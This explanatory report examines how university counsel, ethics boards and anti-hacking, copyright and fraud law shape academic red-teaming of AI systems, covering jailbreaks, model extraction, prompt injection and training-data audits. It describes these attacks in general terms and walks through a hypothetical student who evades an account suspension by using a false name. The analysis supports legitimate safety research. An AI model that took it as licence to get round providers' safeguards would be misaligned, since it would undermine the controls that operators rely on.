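# How Universities' Aversion to Legal Risk Shapes Academic AI Safety Research

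## Who can stop a university research project, and why

Much academic research on AI safety concerns systems that the researchers neither built nor own. University teams try to make commercial chatbots misbehave, measure how often AI products fail, and search training datasets for illegal or private material. Such work can breach a company's terms of service, the contract users accept to use its system, and may fall under laws on hacking, copyright or fraud. It therefore carries legal risk, meaning the chance of a legal threat, lawsuit or prosecution, or of having to pay for a defense, whether or not the claim would succeed. Universities employ staff whose job includes limiting that risk. How many safety studies these staff or the researchers themselves prevent or alter out of caution depends first on who has the power to stop a study.

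Suppose a doctoral student wants to know whether a popular image generator will depict violence against real politicians when a user disguises the request. The company's usage policy forbids such requests, whatever the motive. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) explains that breaching the usage policy also breaches the terms of service, which the company can enforce by closing the account or going to court. The paper reports that companies had already suspended good-faith researchers' accounts without warning, justification or a chance to appeal. A suspension would also prevent the student from using the system for any other project that needs it. The student might go ahead, or might quietly pick another topic, in which case nobody outside the laboratory would hear of the study.

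### Four kinds of research

The student's project is research on jailbreaks, which are inputs that get an AI model to produce output its developer has tried to prevent. Researchers collect them to learn how well a model's safeguards hold. Model extraction means recovering a model's parameters, training data or behavior by querying it, for example by prompting a chatbot until it repeats private text from its training data. Evaluations of deployed systems test how AI products behave once they are available to the public or to paying customers, for example whether a chatbot gives dangerous advice to a user who mentions self-harm. A data audit checks a training dataset, or data collected from a platform, for illegal, private, copyrighted or biased content.

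The categories overlap, since a jailbreak test on a commercial product is also an evaluation of a deployed system, but they differ in what the researcher needs from the company. Anyone can read public posts on many social media sites, but the most prominent AI models require an account, and only the user can see their outputs. As Longpre and colleagues point out, this gives AI developers more control over who studies them than earlier internet companies had. Someone auditing a public dataset may not need an account, but may end up with copies of material that is illegal to possess.

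### The path through the university

A proposal can pass through up to six people or offices before approval. Arrangements vary between universities and countries, and this outline best fits a large American university.

Researchers are the first to decide whether to pursue a project, and often the only ones. A student also needs a supervisor, who answers to the department and to funders and can end a project by declining to fund it or put their name on it. *Navigating the Ethics of Internet Measurement* (2025), an interview study with researchers in the European Union who measure internet traffic and infrastructure, found that they relied heavily on supervisors and experienced colleagues for ethical decisions. Some were unclear about the legal implications of their work, and some left responsibility with the outside companies that supplied their data. These findings are not specific to AI,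 but junior researchers in AI laboratories also learn from supervisors and experienced colleagues.

The next step is ethics review by a committee that protects people affected by research, called an institutional review board (IRB) in the United States. The university appoints the committee, but for research covered by federal rules, university officials cannot approve a study the committee has rejected, though they can halt one it has approved. The committee's remit is narrower than many researchers suppose, because a study that sends prompts to a model and records the replies may involve no human participants and so not need the committee's approval.

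The contracts or sponsored-research office signs grants, data-sharing agreements and company access agreements on the university's behalf, and usually answers to the senior official in charge of research. By refusing to sign, it can end any study that needs the money or the data. It has little power over a student who buys an ordinary subscription and clicks "accept" on the terms. The export-control office, generally part of the same administration, checks whether a project would send restricted technology abroad or share it with foreign nationals. *A Researcher's Guide to Some Legal Risks of Security Research* (Park and Albert, 2024) gives the example of unpublished code or equipment related to cryptography. The office can delay a transfer until the government grants a license, but it seldom affects a project whose researchers will publish their results openly.

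University counsel, the lawyers a university employs or retains, answer to its president and governing board. They represent the institution, not the individual researcher, and researchers in later interviews say they often learned this through bad experiences. Formally, counsel only advise, and a dean or provost issues the refusal, but an administrator who overrules a written warning takes the blame if a lawsuit follows. Counsel can also discourage a project by declining to say whether the university would defend the researcher.

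University lawyers never see many projects. Xiao and colleagues (2025) write in *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* that many academics either do not consider legal risk or assume that the IRB's ethical analysis deals with it. The paper covers attacks on machine-learning models as well as computer security and platform audits, so this observation applies directly to part of AI safety research. A jailbreak study with no human participants, no outside grant and an ordinary account can reach publication without any university office seeing it. Lawyers are more likely to see a data audit that needs a signed agreement or involves illegal images, or a project whose leader is worried enough to ask them. They therefore have the most influence over cautious researchers and formally organized projects.

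### Why counsel may refuse a valuable study

The incentives behind a refusal fit in one line. Let *B* be the benefit that the university itself captures from a study, *p* the probability of a legal threat, and *C* the cost to the university if the threat comes. A university that looks only to its own interests approves the study when

*B* > *p* × *C*.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the image-generator study is worth $20,000 to the university in reputation and future grants. Counsel estimates a 2 percent chance of a legal threat, which would cost the university $2 million in outside lawyers, staff time and a damaged relationship with a donor. The expected cost is $40,000, so the university refuses. Suppose also that the study would lead the company to fix a flaw that would otherwise do $3 million of harm. That public benefit is 75 times the expected legal cost, but the university leaves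 it out of the calculation because it goes to people outside the university.

The decision depends heavily on *p*, and it changes at 1 percent. At half a percent, the expected cost falls to $10,000 and the university approves the same study. University lawyers have little evidence for judging whether a new study's probability is above or below that threshold. Park and Albert note that American courts have decided few cases on security research, and that companies often avoid the expense and bad publicity of suing researchers, though in rare cases a company may sue even when it expects to lose, in order to deter others. They write that institutions often prefer to avoid risk even when a practice is widespread, probably legal and unlikely to provoke a lawsuit, and that institutional lawyers often do not know the field well. Their guide concerns computer security, but a lawyer who has never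 handled a security study is unlikely to know more about jailbreaks.

A lawyer's personal position can make refusal even more likely. If colleagues blame counsel for a lawsuit but never credit them for a discovery, counsel will see *B* as close to zero and almost any *p* as too high. Xiao and colleagues argue against this habit, urging lawyers to manage risk instead of trying to eliminate it. The model also leaves out some reasons a university might approve a project. Universities value academic freedom and the prestige of bold work, and some have defended their researchers in court. Within the model, a legal safe harbor (a promise or rule that good-faith research meeting set conditions will not lead to legal action) lowers *p*, while insurance or free outside counsel lowers *C*. Either change can turn a refusal into an approval, even if the university gives no weight to the public benefit.

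Stopping bad conduct may mean losing some good research. In *Optimal Proof Burdens, Deterrence, and the Chilling of Desirable Behavior*, the law professor Louis Kaplow models a legal system in which a lower burden of proof deters more harmful acts but also discourages more desirable ones. Company terms involve a similar trade-off, because the rule that blocks the student also blocks people who want violent images for their own sake. A refused study therefore doesn't prove that the rule is bad. The present arrangement is still objectionable because neither the university nor the company has much reason to consider what the public loses when good research is blocked.

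### Two theories of the chilling effect

A chilling effect occurs when fear of legal consequences keeps people from doing or publishing lawful and useful work. The idea developed in American free-speech law. In *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), the Supreme Court reasoned that a harsh libel rule would deter critics from making even true statements, because they might doubt that they could prove them in court or fear the expense of trying. *Fear, Risk and the First Amendment* (Schauer, 1978) set out the standard theory of chilling effects.

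*Understanding Chilling Effects* (Penney, 2022) sets out Schauer's reasoning and then argues against it. Schauer treats a chilling effect as a form of deterrence, separate from the deterrence of unlawful acts, which the law intends. Because rules are imprecise and courts make mistakes, a rational person who believes an act is lawful must still allow for the chance that a court will disagree. That chance, together with the cost of a defense, makes some lawful acts not worth the risk. The university in the example above makes the same calculation.

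Penney objects that people rarely reason this way. They often do not know the law, and studies of deterrence, most of them about crime, tend to find small effects or none. Fear of punishment also fails to explain cases where no one faces punishment. Penney's main example is an earlier study of 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects, before and after the June 2013 revelations about surveillance by the US National Security Agency. Average monthly views fell by 19.5 percent afterwards, and the trend changed from rising to falling, while comparison groups of less sensitive articles showed no similar change. Reading the articles was legal throughout. A defender of Schauer could reply that readers feared coming under suspicion, which is also a harm, though a vaguer one than a legal penalty.

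Penney proposes that chilling effects result mainly from conformity. When people are unsure whether something is allowed, they copy what others like them do. The theory draws on experiments such as Muzafer Sherif's in the 1930s, in which people in a dark room judged how far a stationary point of light had moved. Their answers varied widely when they were alone but converged in groups of three, and they kept to the group's answer when later tested alone. According to this theory, an ordinary statute has a rather weak chilling effect, and a threat aimed at a particular person has a much stronger one. In an interview with Hendrix (2026), *A Roadmap for Confronting the Chilling Effects of Censorship*, Penney lists four conditions that strengthen the effect: observation, uncertainty, personal targeting, and the power of whoever makes the threat. A letter from a large technology company's lawyers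 to a named student would meet at least three of them.

No one has tested the two theories against each other on AI researchers. The nearest evidence comes from Longpre and colleagues, who observe that many researchers begin only after watching others go first, and then keep their own methods close to those precedents. That looks like conformity, but it would also be rational for someone using what happened to the first team to estimate *p*. It seems plausible that Schauer's theory describes university counsel, who know the law and are paid to weigh it, and that Penney's describes laboratories where nobody has read the statute. Clearer law should lead to more of the missing research if Schauer is right, but if Penney is right it may do little until researchers see respected colleagues do such work without coming to harm.

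### Five outcomes

Legal caution can do more to a study than prevent it. The table follows the student's project to five possible ends.

| Outcome | What the student does | What outsiders can later see |
|---|---|---|
| Abandoned | Drops the question | Usually nothing |
| Redesigned | Tests only text prompts, or milder images | A paper that may not mention the original plan |
| Moved to another system | Tests a model that anyone can download and run | A paper about a product that fewer people use |
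| Done but unpublished | Runs the tests and tells a few colleagues | Nothing, unless someone talks |
| Done regardless | Runs the tests and publishes | The paper, and any legal dispute that follows |

*The Legal Risks That Chill Good-Faith Security Research* (Pisaniello, Park and Thomas, 2026) reports that some security and platform researchers abandoned projects, withheld findings or avoided subjects, while others carried on. Longpre and colleagues write that AI researchers have an incentive to study milder attacks, or text instead of more provocative images, and tend to share sensitive results only with close contacts. Their points come from informal discussions among themselves and colleagues, and they were arguing for a safe harbor, so their account is better evidence that researchers make such choices than of how often they do.

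A team's switch to another system is the hardest outcome to interpret. Researchers want to test products that millions of people use, but rigorous work often requires access to a model's internal workings and a version that does not change during the study. Commercial developers rarely offer either. A team may therefore pick a downloadable model because it suits the study better, or because the team wants to avoid a lawsuit.

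### Studies that leave no record

Measuring the effect means comparing the research that exists with the research that would have existed without the legal risk. Penney told Hendrix that surveys have difficulty with this kind of comparison because they ask people what they would have done without the threat. The Wikipedia study avoided the problem by using the site's traffic logs, where a loss of readers shows up as a drop in traffic, but no comparable log exists for research ideas.

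Interviews also reach only some of the people affected by legal risk. For *Sticking their heads out above the parapets*, Park and Thomas (2026) spoke to 36 researchers in the United Kingdom and the United States about 130 projects and incidents, and to eight professionals who support researchers in legal difficulty. Park's public call for participants, *Research on legal risk experiences*, posted on a security forum, invited anyone who had thought seriously about legal risk, "even if nothing more came of it". That wording brings in some abandoned projects, but not a student who changed topic on a supervisor's hint and never thought of the matter as legal, and it is unlikely to reach people who left the field years ago. The Center for Democracy & Technology, an American non-profit, had earlier interviewed 20 security researchers. According to Help Net Security's *How security researchers deal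 with risks stemming from their activities*, the first participants suggested others, and all could describe the experiences of people they knew. These second-hand accounts broaden the coverage a little, but referrals tend to lead to people who are still active.

*Under Pressure* (Doe and Whittaker, 2026) reports a pilot survey of journalists and security researchers in which half of the respondents had received at least one legal threat. This is not a reliable estimate of how common threats are in those groups, because people who have been threatened may be more likely to respond. It also can't be used to estimate how many academics or AI researchers have been threatened.

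Interviews miss people who gave up early, which makes the effect of legal caution look too small. They also attract people with a grievance, and a researcher may blame the lawyers for a project that was failing anyway. Both make the effect look too large. Without a count of the studies that researchers considered, no one can say whether interviews overstate or understate the effect overall.

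## What anti-hacking, copyright and fraud laws say about testing AI

Three federal laws matter most when a university lawyer in the United States estimates the chance that a company or prosecutor will threaten legal action over AI testing. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) is the main federal law against hacking. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids bypassing technical locks on copyrighted works. The federal wire fraud statute punishes schemes that use deception to obtain money or property. None of these laws mentions AI research, so legal scholars have to work out by analogy how they apply. The scholars are fairly confident about break-ins and sabotage, but much less so about the most common kind of test, in which a paying user sends requests that the company has forbidden.

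### Two prohibitions in the CFAA

Congress passed the first version of the CFAA in 1984 as a narrow law and has expanded it several times since. Its central provision applies to anyone who intentionally accesses a computer "without authorization", or who "exceeds authorized access", and obtains information by doing so. The first phrase covers outsiders, who have no permission to use the computer at all, and the second covers insiders who have some permission but go beyond it. A chatbot subscriber counts as an insider. Courts apply the provision to practically any computer on the internet, including those behind every commercial AI service. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, complains in *Rebooting the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act* (2025) that Congress never made clear what the two phrases mean.

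The Act also forbids intentionally damaging a computer by knowingly sending a program, information, code or command, and this applies to both insiders and outsiders. "Damage" means any impairment to the integrity or availability of data, a program, a system or information. Courts have generally held that merely revealing confidential information is not damage, which helps researchers whose tests extract something from a model without disrupting it.

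The CFAA is both a criminal and a civil law, so an academic could face charges from prosecutors or a lawsuit from a company. To sue, a company must usually have lost at least $5,000, which can include the cost of investigating an incident and restoring a system. Unlike a prosecutor, a company has no duty to consider whether a case would serve the public.

### What *Van Buren* narrowed

Until 2021, the meaning of "exceeds authorized access" in the CFAA depended on where a case arose, so the same test of an AI system could be a federal crime in Massachusetts and lawful in California. Siva Kumar, Penney and colleagues (2020), in *Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research*, counted four federal appeals courts that read the phrase broadly and three that read it narrowly. Under the broad reading, a person could violate the CFAA by using permitted access for an improper purpose, which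 usually meant breaching a policy or the terms of service. The narrow reading required the person to get past a technical barrier.

Some academics asked a court to settle the matter before they started work. In *Sandvig v. Sessions*, four researchers and a journalism organization sued the government in June 2016. Two of the researchers, Christo Wilson and Alan Mislove, planned to audit employment websites and acknowledged that giving false information or creating fake accounts would breach the sites' terms. In 2020 a federal court in Washington found that the plan would not expose them to criminal liability under the CFAA. The ruling took nearly four years, most of the length of a doctorate. The case concerned online platforms, but an AI audit that relied on invented users would raise the same issue.

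The Supreme Court addressed the disagreement in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police officer in Georgia, had searched a police database in return for money in an FBI sting. He was allowed to use the database, but only for police work. The Court held, by six votes to three, that he had not violated the CFAA. Under its "gates-up-or-down" test, a person either can or cannot enter a computer system, or an area within it such as a file, folder or database. Someone who can enter does not exceed authorized access by using the information there for a forbidden purpose.

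For AI researchers, this removed much of the danger that breaching a usage policy would automatically be a federal crime. But in a footnote, the Court declined to decide whether a gate must be technical, such as a password, or whether a contract or policy can also create one. According to the American Constitution Society's *The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act After Van Buren*, the justices "stopped short of completely resolving the circuit split". They also did not explain how to divide a system into areas when it is more complicated than a set of files and folders.

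### The 2022 charging policy

In May 2022 the Justice Department instructed federal prosecutors not to bring CFAA charges over good-faith security research. The policy covers people who access a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, who design their work to avoid harm, and who use the results mainly to make that kind of product or its users safer. Under the policy, merely breaching a public website's terms, for example by using a pseudonym on a social network that forbids them, is not enough to justify charges. But if a system's owner expressly withdraws someone's permission in writing, prosecutors may treat any later access as unauthorized.

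The policy binds only federal prosecutors. State prosecutors can still use state anti-hacking laws, some of which closely resemble the CFAA, and companies can still sue. The department can also change the policy without Congress. These limits apply to all security researchers, but AI researchers face another one, because much of what they look for is not a security flaw in the usual sense. A security engineer would recognize a flaw in a chatbot that reveals one customer's messages to another, but may not see one in a chatbot that gives worse medical advice to women. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy lists discrimination, inaccuracy, toxic output and synthetic intimate images among the problems that existing protections may leave out.

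### Britain's older and stricter statute

Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 has neither a defense for good-faith research nor a rule like the one in *Van Buren*. Section 1 makes it an offense to cause a computer to perform a function with intent to gain access to a program or data, knowing that the access is unauthorized. Under section 17, access is unauthorized if the person is not entitled to control that kind of access and lacks consent from someone who is. The prosecution need not prove damage, financial loss or a bad motive, and the maximum sentence is two years in prison. Unauthorized acts that impair a computer, including reckless ones, are a separate offense.

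In *DPP v Bignell* (1997), which had facts much like Van Buren's, England's High Court held that two police officers who had obtained car-registration details for private reasons had not committed the section 1 offense. The House of Lords questioned its reasoning two years later. A subscriber who sends an AI system forbidden requests could argue that the company consented to the access and objected only to how the subscriber used it. A prosecutor could reply that the terms limited the consent and that the subscriber knew it.

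Britain's Computer Misuse Act does not let companies sue, so a British researcher has less to fear from a company's lawyers under this law than an American has under the CFAA. Campaigners have long sought a statutory defense, but for now British researchers have to rely on prosecutors deciding that a case would not be in the public interest.

### From hacking computers to questioning models

In a study published a year before *Van Buren*, Siva Kumar and colleagues examined whether eight kinds of attack on machine-learning systems would violate the CFAA's access rule, under either reading, or its damage rule. They assumed a legitimate paying user of an image-recognition service whose terms, modeled on Google's at the time, banned reverse engineering, disruption and building databases from results. The table shows their conclusions, with three similar kinds of attack combined in the second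 row.

| What the researcher does | Access rule, narrow reading | Access rule, broad reading | Damage rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gets the model to give a wrong answer | No violation | No violation | No violation |
| Copies a model, or learns about its training data, through queries | No violation | Possible | No violation |
| Makes the model do a task it was not built for | No violation | Violation | Violation |
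| Contaminates the training data | No violation | Possible | Violation |
| Tampers with a model before users download it | Violation | Violation | Possible |
| Exploits flaws in the surrounding software | Violation | Violation | Violation |

Siva Kumar and colleagues predicted that the Supreme Court would choose the narrow reading, and it largely did. On their analysis, the access rule now poses little threat to someone who only sends queries and studies the replies, as most research on model extraction does. They had welcomed the prospect of a narrow reading, arguing that terms of service mostly deter researchers, since serious attackers ignore them, and that companies would have to build better technical defenses if they could no longer rely on a contract to keep people out.

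The analysis applies only imperfectly to today's chatbots and image generators. In the first row, even the broad reading produced no violation, but only because the assumed terms did not forbid users to mislead the model. Many current usage policies do forbid attempts to defeat safeguards, so a court that still allowed contract terms to limit access might find a violation. The third row also poses a problem for jailbreak research, because on the paper's reasoning, making a model do an unintended task impairs its "integrity" even if no other user notices.

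After *Van Buren*, three of the paper's four authors returned to the subject in *Ignore Safety Directions. Violate the CFAA?* (Albert, Penney and Siva Kumar, 2024). They examine prompt injection, which they define broadly as input, including jailbreaks, that makes a language model behave in ways its designer did not want. They conclude that there is a reasonable but not conclusive case that such testing violates the CFAA, even when researchers do it in good faith.

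They find the clearest legal exposure where a tester had no permission to use the system at all, for example after bypassing a login. Obtaining any information from the system can then complete the offense. Good motives do not help, because the only intent required is the intent to gain access. A researcher is safe if the company has agreed to the test, because the access is then authorized.

Most academic testers have an ordinary account, so their liability depends on what counts as an "area" of an AI model. Suppose a subscriber prompts a chatbot until it repeats confidential text from its training data. Albert and colleagues show that different passages of *Van Buren* point to different answers. Some describe the violation as "entering" an off-limits part of the computer, which the subscriber has not done by typing into the chat box. Other passages describe it as "obtaining" information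 located in an off-limits area, however the person got it. Under that wording the subscriber may have broken the law, particularly if a court treats a safety filter as a gate.

*The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) takes a firmer view, calling it a stretch to describe such prompting as hacking. The user has asked a question and received an answer, without bypassing a code restriction or faking a password. The paper extends the point to models that anyone can download, arguing that even a person who removes the safeguards has not broken into anything, because the developer has already handed over the whole model. If this is right, the teams that move their work from commercial products to downloadable models avoid most of their exposure under the CFAA, as well as the risk of suspension.

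Model extraction seems legally riskier than jailbreak testing under the access rule, though neither paper puts it that way and a court might disagree. When a student gets an image generator to produce a forbidden picture, the picture did not exist until the student asked for it, so it is hard to say that the student obtained information from an area where the company kept it. Training data, by contrast, already existed, and the company may have tried to keep it secret.

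Albert and colleagues argue that, under the damage rule, a test that only retrieves information is unlikely to count as damage, but one that slows the service for other customers or changes what the model tells them may well count. They rely partly on *Pulte Homes v. Laborers' International Union* (2011), in which an appeals court found that a union could have caused damage by sending a company so many calls and emails that its systems could not cope. A short interruption can be enough. The paper is also more cautious than its 2020 predecessor about calling it damage to make a model do unintended tasks, and says that this could be damage where it also affects other users. This helps jailbreak researchers, whose tests normally stay within their own accounts.

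Even if a test affects others, the company might have trouble proving that the test was the cause. Large models sometimes behave in ways their developers did not foresee, and a lasting change in behavior might have come from the model's training. Intent is even harder to prove when the input reaches the model through an unwitting third person, because that person, not the researcher, accessed the system. Both difficulties make a conviction or a successful lawsuit less likely, but a researcher would raise them after the case had begun, when the university was already paying for lawyers.

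A researcher could also argue that the US Constitution protects a prompt written in plain English as speech. The closest precedent Albert and colleagues could find is *MBTA v. Anderson* (2008), in which the Boston transit authority tried to stop three MIT students from giving a conference talk about weaknesses in its fare system. The authority claimed that the talk itself would be a damaging "transmission" under the CFAA. At a hearing, the judge suggested that the word meant something more technical than a lecture, but the case ended without a written opinion on the point.

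Companies sometimes describe prompting as hacking. When *The New York Times* sued OpenAI for copyright infringement, OpenAI told the court that the newspaper had "hacked" ChatGPT by using deceptive prompts that broke its terms of use. OpenAI was defending itself against a newspaper, not bringing a CFAA claim against academic researchers. A university lawyer may still notice that a leading AI company has used the word for a method that researchers also use.

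Tests of AI agents, which can take actions on other computers, create a further risk because the agent may break into someone else's system. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2026) advised companies that test agents with reduced safety controls to record their risk assessment, the containment measures they relied on and the names of those who approved the test. Such a record can help defend against an accusation of recklessness. University laboratories that give agents internet access have the same reason to keep one.

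### Section 1201 and the exemption that researchers did not get

Section 1201, which Congress added to copyright law in 1998, bans breaking the digital locks that control access to copyrighted works. Software is a copyrighted work, so the ban can apply to a researcher who breaks a program's encryption to examine it, even if the researcher never makes an unlawful copy. The statute contains permanent exemptions, including ones for encryption research and security testing. Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can also grant temporary exemptions on the recommendation of the Register of Copyrights, who heads the US Copyright Office (Federal Register, 2024). One temporary exemption already protects good-faith security research.

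In the round that began in 2023, AI researchers petitioned for an exemption that would have covered research on the trustworthiness of AI, including bias and other harmful output as well as security. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, a group of academics supported them, as did the Hacking Policy Council, a coalition that lobbies for legal protection of security research. The Justice Department and members of Congress also wrote to the Copyright Office in favor of protecting AI research. Trade groups representing copyright owners opposed the exemption. After written comments and three days of hearings in April 2024, the Register recommended refusing it, and the Librarian adopted that recommendation in October.

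The rulemaking acknowledged the benefits of red teaming, which means testing a system by trying to make it fail or misbehave. But the Register refused the exemption on the grounds that the researchers' difficulties came from the companies' control over their own online platforms, not from section 1201. An exemption from section 1201 cannot stop a company from closing an account or enforcing its terms of service, which were the researchers' main fears.

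The Center for Cybersecurity Policy, writing from the supporters' side, sees the Copyright Office's reasoning as partly good news. The Office said that three common practices do not by themselves violate section 1201: using prompts to get around a model's safeguards, opening a new account after a suspension, and getting around limits on how quickly a user can send requests. A researcher threatened under section 1201 over one of these practices could cite the Office's analysis. However, a court would not have to follow it, and a researcher who had to break encryption to study bias would still lack clear protection, because the existing exemption is for security.

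Companies continue to test how far section 1201 reaches. Google used it to sue SerpApi, a company that collects Google's search results automatically. Techdirt reported in July 2026 that a judge had dismissed the suit but left Google free to file it again. Academics who audit platforms also collect pages automatically, so it matters to them whether a measure against automated collection counts as a lock on a copyrighted work.

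The U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026) describes the start of the next round, including a notice of October 28, 2026, that grouped the requests for new or expanded exemptions into ten classes. Supporters must file their first comments by December 7, 2026, and opponents by February 22, 2027, with replies due on March 22. Gayed (2026), in *The Copyright Office Renewed Every Repair Exemption but One*, an investors' newsletter, names six of the ten classes: captioning, disc playback, smart televisions, repair and two on video games. None of those six concerns AI research. Any exemptions from this round will run from October 2027 to October 2030, so a request not included in it would ordinarily have to wait for the following round.

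People who audit training data have more to gain from the exemptions already in force. The Office intends to renew the one for security research and two others that let researchers at non-profit academic institutions break digital locks to analyze large collections of text and other works. As Gayed reports, the Office also accepted, in reply to the Association of American Publishers, that researchers can use the exemption for such analysis to compile datasets for training AI models. The exemption's other conditions still apply, and it does not protect a researcher who merely subscribes to a chatbot and wants to test it.

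### Fraud law and the age-check study

Researchers still need to worry about criminal law, although *Van Buren*, the 2022 policy and the section 1201 exemptions have encouraged them to believe otherwise. Xiao and colleagues planned a study of how easily people could fool commercial systems that check the ages of internet users. They designed it with ethics and the CFAA in mind, with help from a legal clinic, and made sure that their equipment would never gain unauthorized access. They still had another legal problem, because the study required them to give the systems false information, some of it involving government identity documents.

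Getting past an age check with false information is deception, whether or not it is hacking, and several American laws punish deception. The wire fraud law is the broadest. A prosecutor must show a material deception, an intent to defraud, the use of interstate communications (which includes almost anything done over the internet), and a scheme that would have deprived the victim of money or property if it had succeeded. Separate identity fraud laws made the age-check study especially difficult, but they would not normally matter to someone testing a chatbot.

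Researchers can risk fraud charges even if they do not profit, because the information they obtain may count as property. In *Carpenter v. United States* (1987), the Supreme Court held that confidential business information can be property. A researcher who uses a false identity to learn how a company's model works may therefore have obtained property by deception. In May 2025, the Court held in *Kousisis v. United States* that prosecutors need not prove that a fraud was meant to cause economic loss. That weakens the defense that the company lost nothing because the researcher paid the full subscription price. Prosecutors must still show that the defendant set out to obtain money or property, and it is uncertain whether a court would regard access to a chatbot as either.

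Prosecutors used this theory against Aaron Swartz, a programmer and activist who had downloaded academic articles in bulk from JSTOR, a digital library. They charged him with wire fraud as well as CFAA offenses, arguing that he had committed fraud by hiding who was behind the downloads. Swartz died in 2013, before trial, so no court ruled on the argument. *Law and Adversarial Machine Learning* (2018) predicted that prosecutors would also bring wire fraud charges over attacks on AI systems, because they commonly seek the more serious charge.

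Researchers facing a fraud claim can cite *Desnick v. ABC* (1995), in which a federal appeals court rejected such a claim against a television program that had sent people with hidden cameras to an eye clinic. The court said that a scheme to expose bad practices to the public is not fraudulent. Other courts have been less favorable to undercover reporters. The argument also helps most when a test reveals misconduct, and a useful study may instead find that a model's safeguards work well.

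Xiao and colleagues say that some attacks on AI models can involve fraud, since a researcher may pretend to be someone else in a prompt. That seems a much weaker basis for a case than a false name on a sign-up form, because fraud law grew out of disputes in which one person deceived another, and a language model is not a person who can own or lose property. Xiao and colleagues worry more about governments than about companies. A state that wants websites to check ages might be tempted to prosecute researchers who show that the checks don't work. In 2021 the governor of Missouri threatened criminal action against someone who had revealed that a state website was exposing private data. A similar threat against a public university, whatever its legal merits, would come from a government that helps fund it.

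### One student and two accounts

The table follows a hypothetical in which the student who wanted to test an image generator goes ahead. The student opens an account, sends requests that the usage policy forbids, and loses the account, then opens a second one under a false name, finishes the tests and publishes the results. For each step, the table shows how strong a case a company or prosecutor would have in the United States.

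| Step | Main laws involved | Strength of the case |
|---|---|---|
| Opens an account in the student's own name | None, but the student accepts a contract | None |
| Sends forbidden requests | Contract; CFAA access rule | Strong in contract, weak under the CFAA |
| Loses the account | None | No new violation, but permission has ended |
| Opens a second account under a false name | Contract; CFAA; wire fraud | Strong in contract, serious under the CFAA, uncertain in fraud |
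| Publishes the results | Possibly contract | Weak under the CFAA and fraud law |

The forbidden requests breach the terms, and that alone can have consequences. But *Van Buren* makes it difficult to treat the breach as a CFAA violation, because the student has permission to use the system and obtains only pictures that it makes on request. The requests do not stop anyone else from using the service, so the damage rule should not apply, and in the Copyright Office's view they do not violate section 1201. The 2022 policy might also protect the student, if a prosecutor agreed that it is a security flaw for a generator to depict violence against politicians when asked.

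The suspension affects the student's legal position more than anything the student has done. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), a federal appeals court held that a company had accessed Facebook without authorization when it continued after a written demand to stop. *Van Buren* did not overrule that decision. By opening a second account, the student risks being treated as an outsider, for whom Albert and colleagues find the clearest liability, instead of an insider, for whom the law is fairly lenient. The student could argue that an automated notice closed one account and did not ban its owner from the service. A letter from the company's lawyers would make that argument much harder. To sue, the company would also have to show enough loss, which might be difficult if the student paid for the account and disrupted nothing.

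The false name adds the possibility of fraud, because the company would presumably have refused the account if it had known who was applying. A prosecutor would still have to prove intent to defraud and identify the property at stake, and the student would cite *Desnick*. A federal prosecution over one image-generator study seems unlikely. But the false name lets the company's lawyers accuse the student of dishonesty in a letter to the university, and administrators may find it harder to defend a student who lied than one who broke a usage policy. The Copyright Office does not consider opening a new account after a suspension a violation of section 1201, though the same act can be the most dangerous part of the study under federal fraud law.

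Publishing the study adds little legal risk. The judge in the Boston transit case doubted that a talk could be a damaging transmission, and constitutional protection for speech is strongest at this stage. But the company can learn what happened from the paper, since a careful methods section would describe the second account. A student who left it out to avoid trouble would make the study harder to check.

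In Britain, it would be unclear whether the company had consented to the first set of requests. The second account would be harder to defend, because the suspension is evidence that the student knew the company had withdrawn its consent, and the Act has no defense based on the research's value.

An American lawyer who followed this reasoning could reasonably approve the study on condition that the student stop if the company closes the account. That condition would remove most of the risk under the CFAA and fraud law, but it would also let the company end the study whenever it chose.

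## What AI companies' terms allow researchers to do

Most AI companies' terms forbid outsiders to attack a model's safeguards without permission, although academics often do this and publish the results. A student studying an image generator breaches the contract with the first forbidden request, even if the student stops as soon as the company closes the account.

### How a usage policy becomes a contract

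Under OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), in force since January 1, using ChatGPT counts as agreeing to the terms, and every user must also follow the company's separate usage policies. American courts generally enforce terms that a person accepted by clicking a button, so the contract probably binds a student who has read neither document.

If a user breaches the terms, OpenAI can warn them, suspend or close their account, or take legal action. The terms also allow OpenAI to close an account without a breach if someone's use "could cause risk or harm" to the company. The user can appeal to the support team. Most disputes go to private arbitration, but either side can ask a court to stop "unauthorized use or abuse" of the service, an exception that helps the company more than the user. If OpenAI wrongly closes an account, its liability is limited to the greater of $100 and the amount the user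 paid over the previous year, which would fall far short of the cost of an abandoned study.

A company that sued a student for damages would have difficulty recovering much, because contract law mainly compensates for losses, and a student who paid for the account and disrupted nothing has caused few. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* also questions whether developers can enforce these terms, since copyright largely does not protect a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behavior) or its outputs. The paper found no developer that had gone beyond suspending accounts to seek money or a court order.

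The university may have more to lose than the student. If someone signs up with a university email address, OpenAI may move the account into the university's business account, whose administrators can then restrict it and read its contents. A separate Services Agreement covers business accounts and the API, which lets programs send requests to a model. The May 2025 version makes the customer responsible for everything its users do. Under that version, OpenAI can ask the university to suspend a user, and can suspend the university's own access if the university violates the agreement.

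The same agreement rules out claims for indirect losses, such as lost profits, unless the customer breaks the service's usage rules. It also limits total damages to one year's fees, except in cases such as "willful misconduct". Because a jailbreak study is deliberate, counsel cannot be sure that the limit would apply. This uncertainty raises *C*, the cost to the university if a legal threat comes.

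A university that negotiates its own order form can reduce these risks. The order form overrides OpenAI's general policies where they conflict, so it could permit a particular study. Later policy changes mostly do not affect a signed order form, which is useful for long projects because OpenAI logged 14 changes to its usage policies between February 2021 and October 2026. But OpenAI would have to agree, and few doctoral students can get a contracts office to ask.

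### What a laboratory loses with an account

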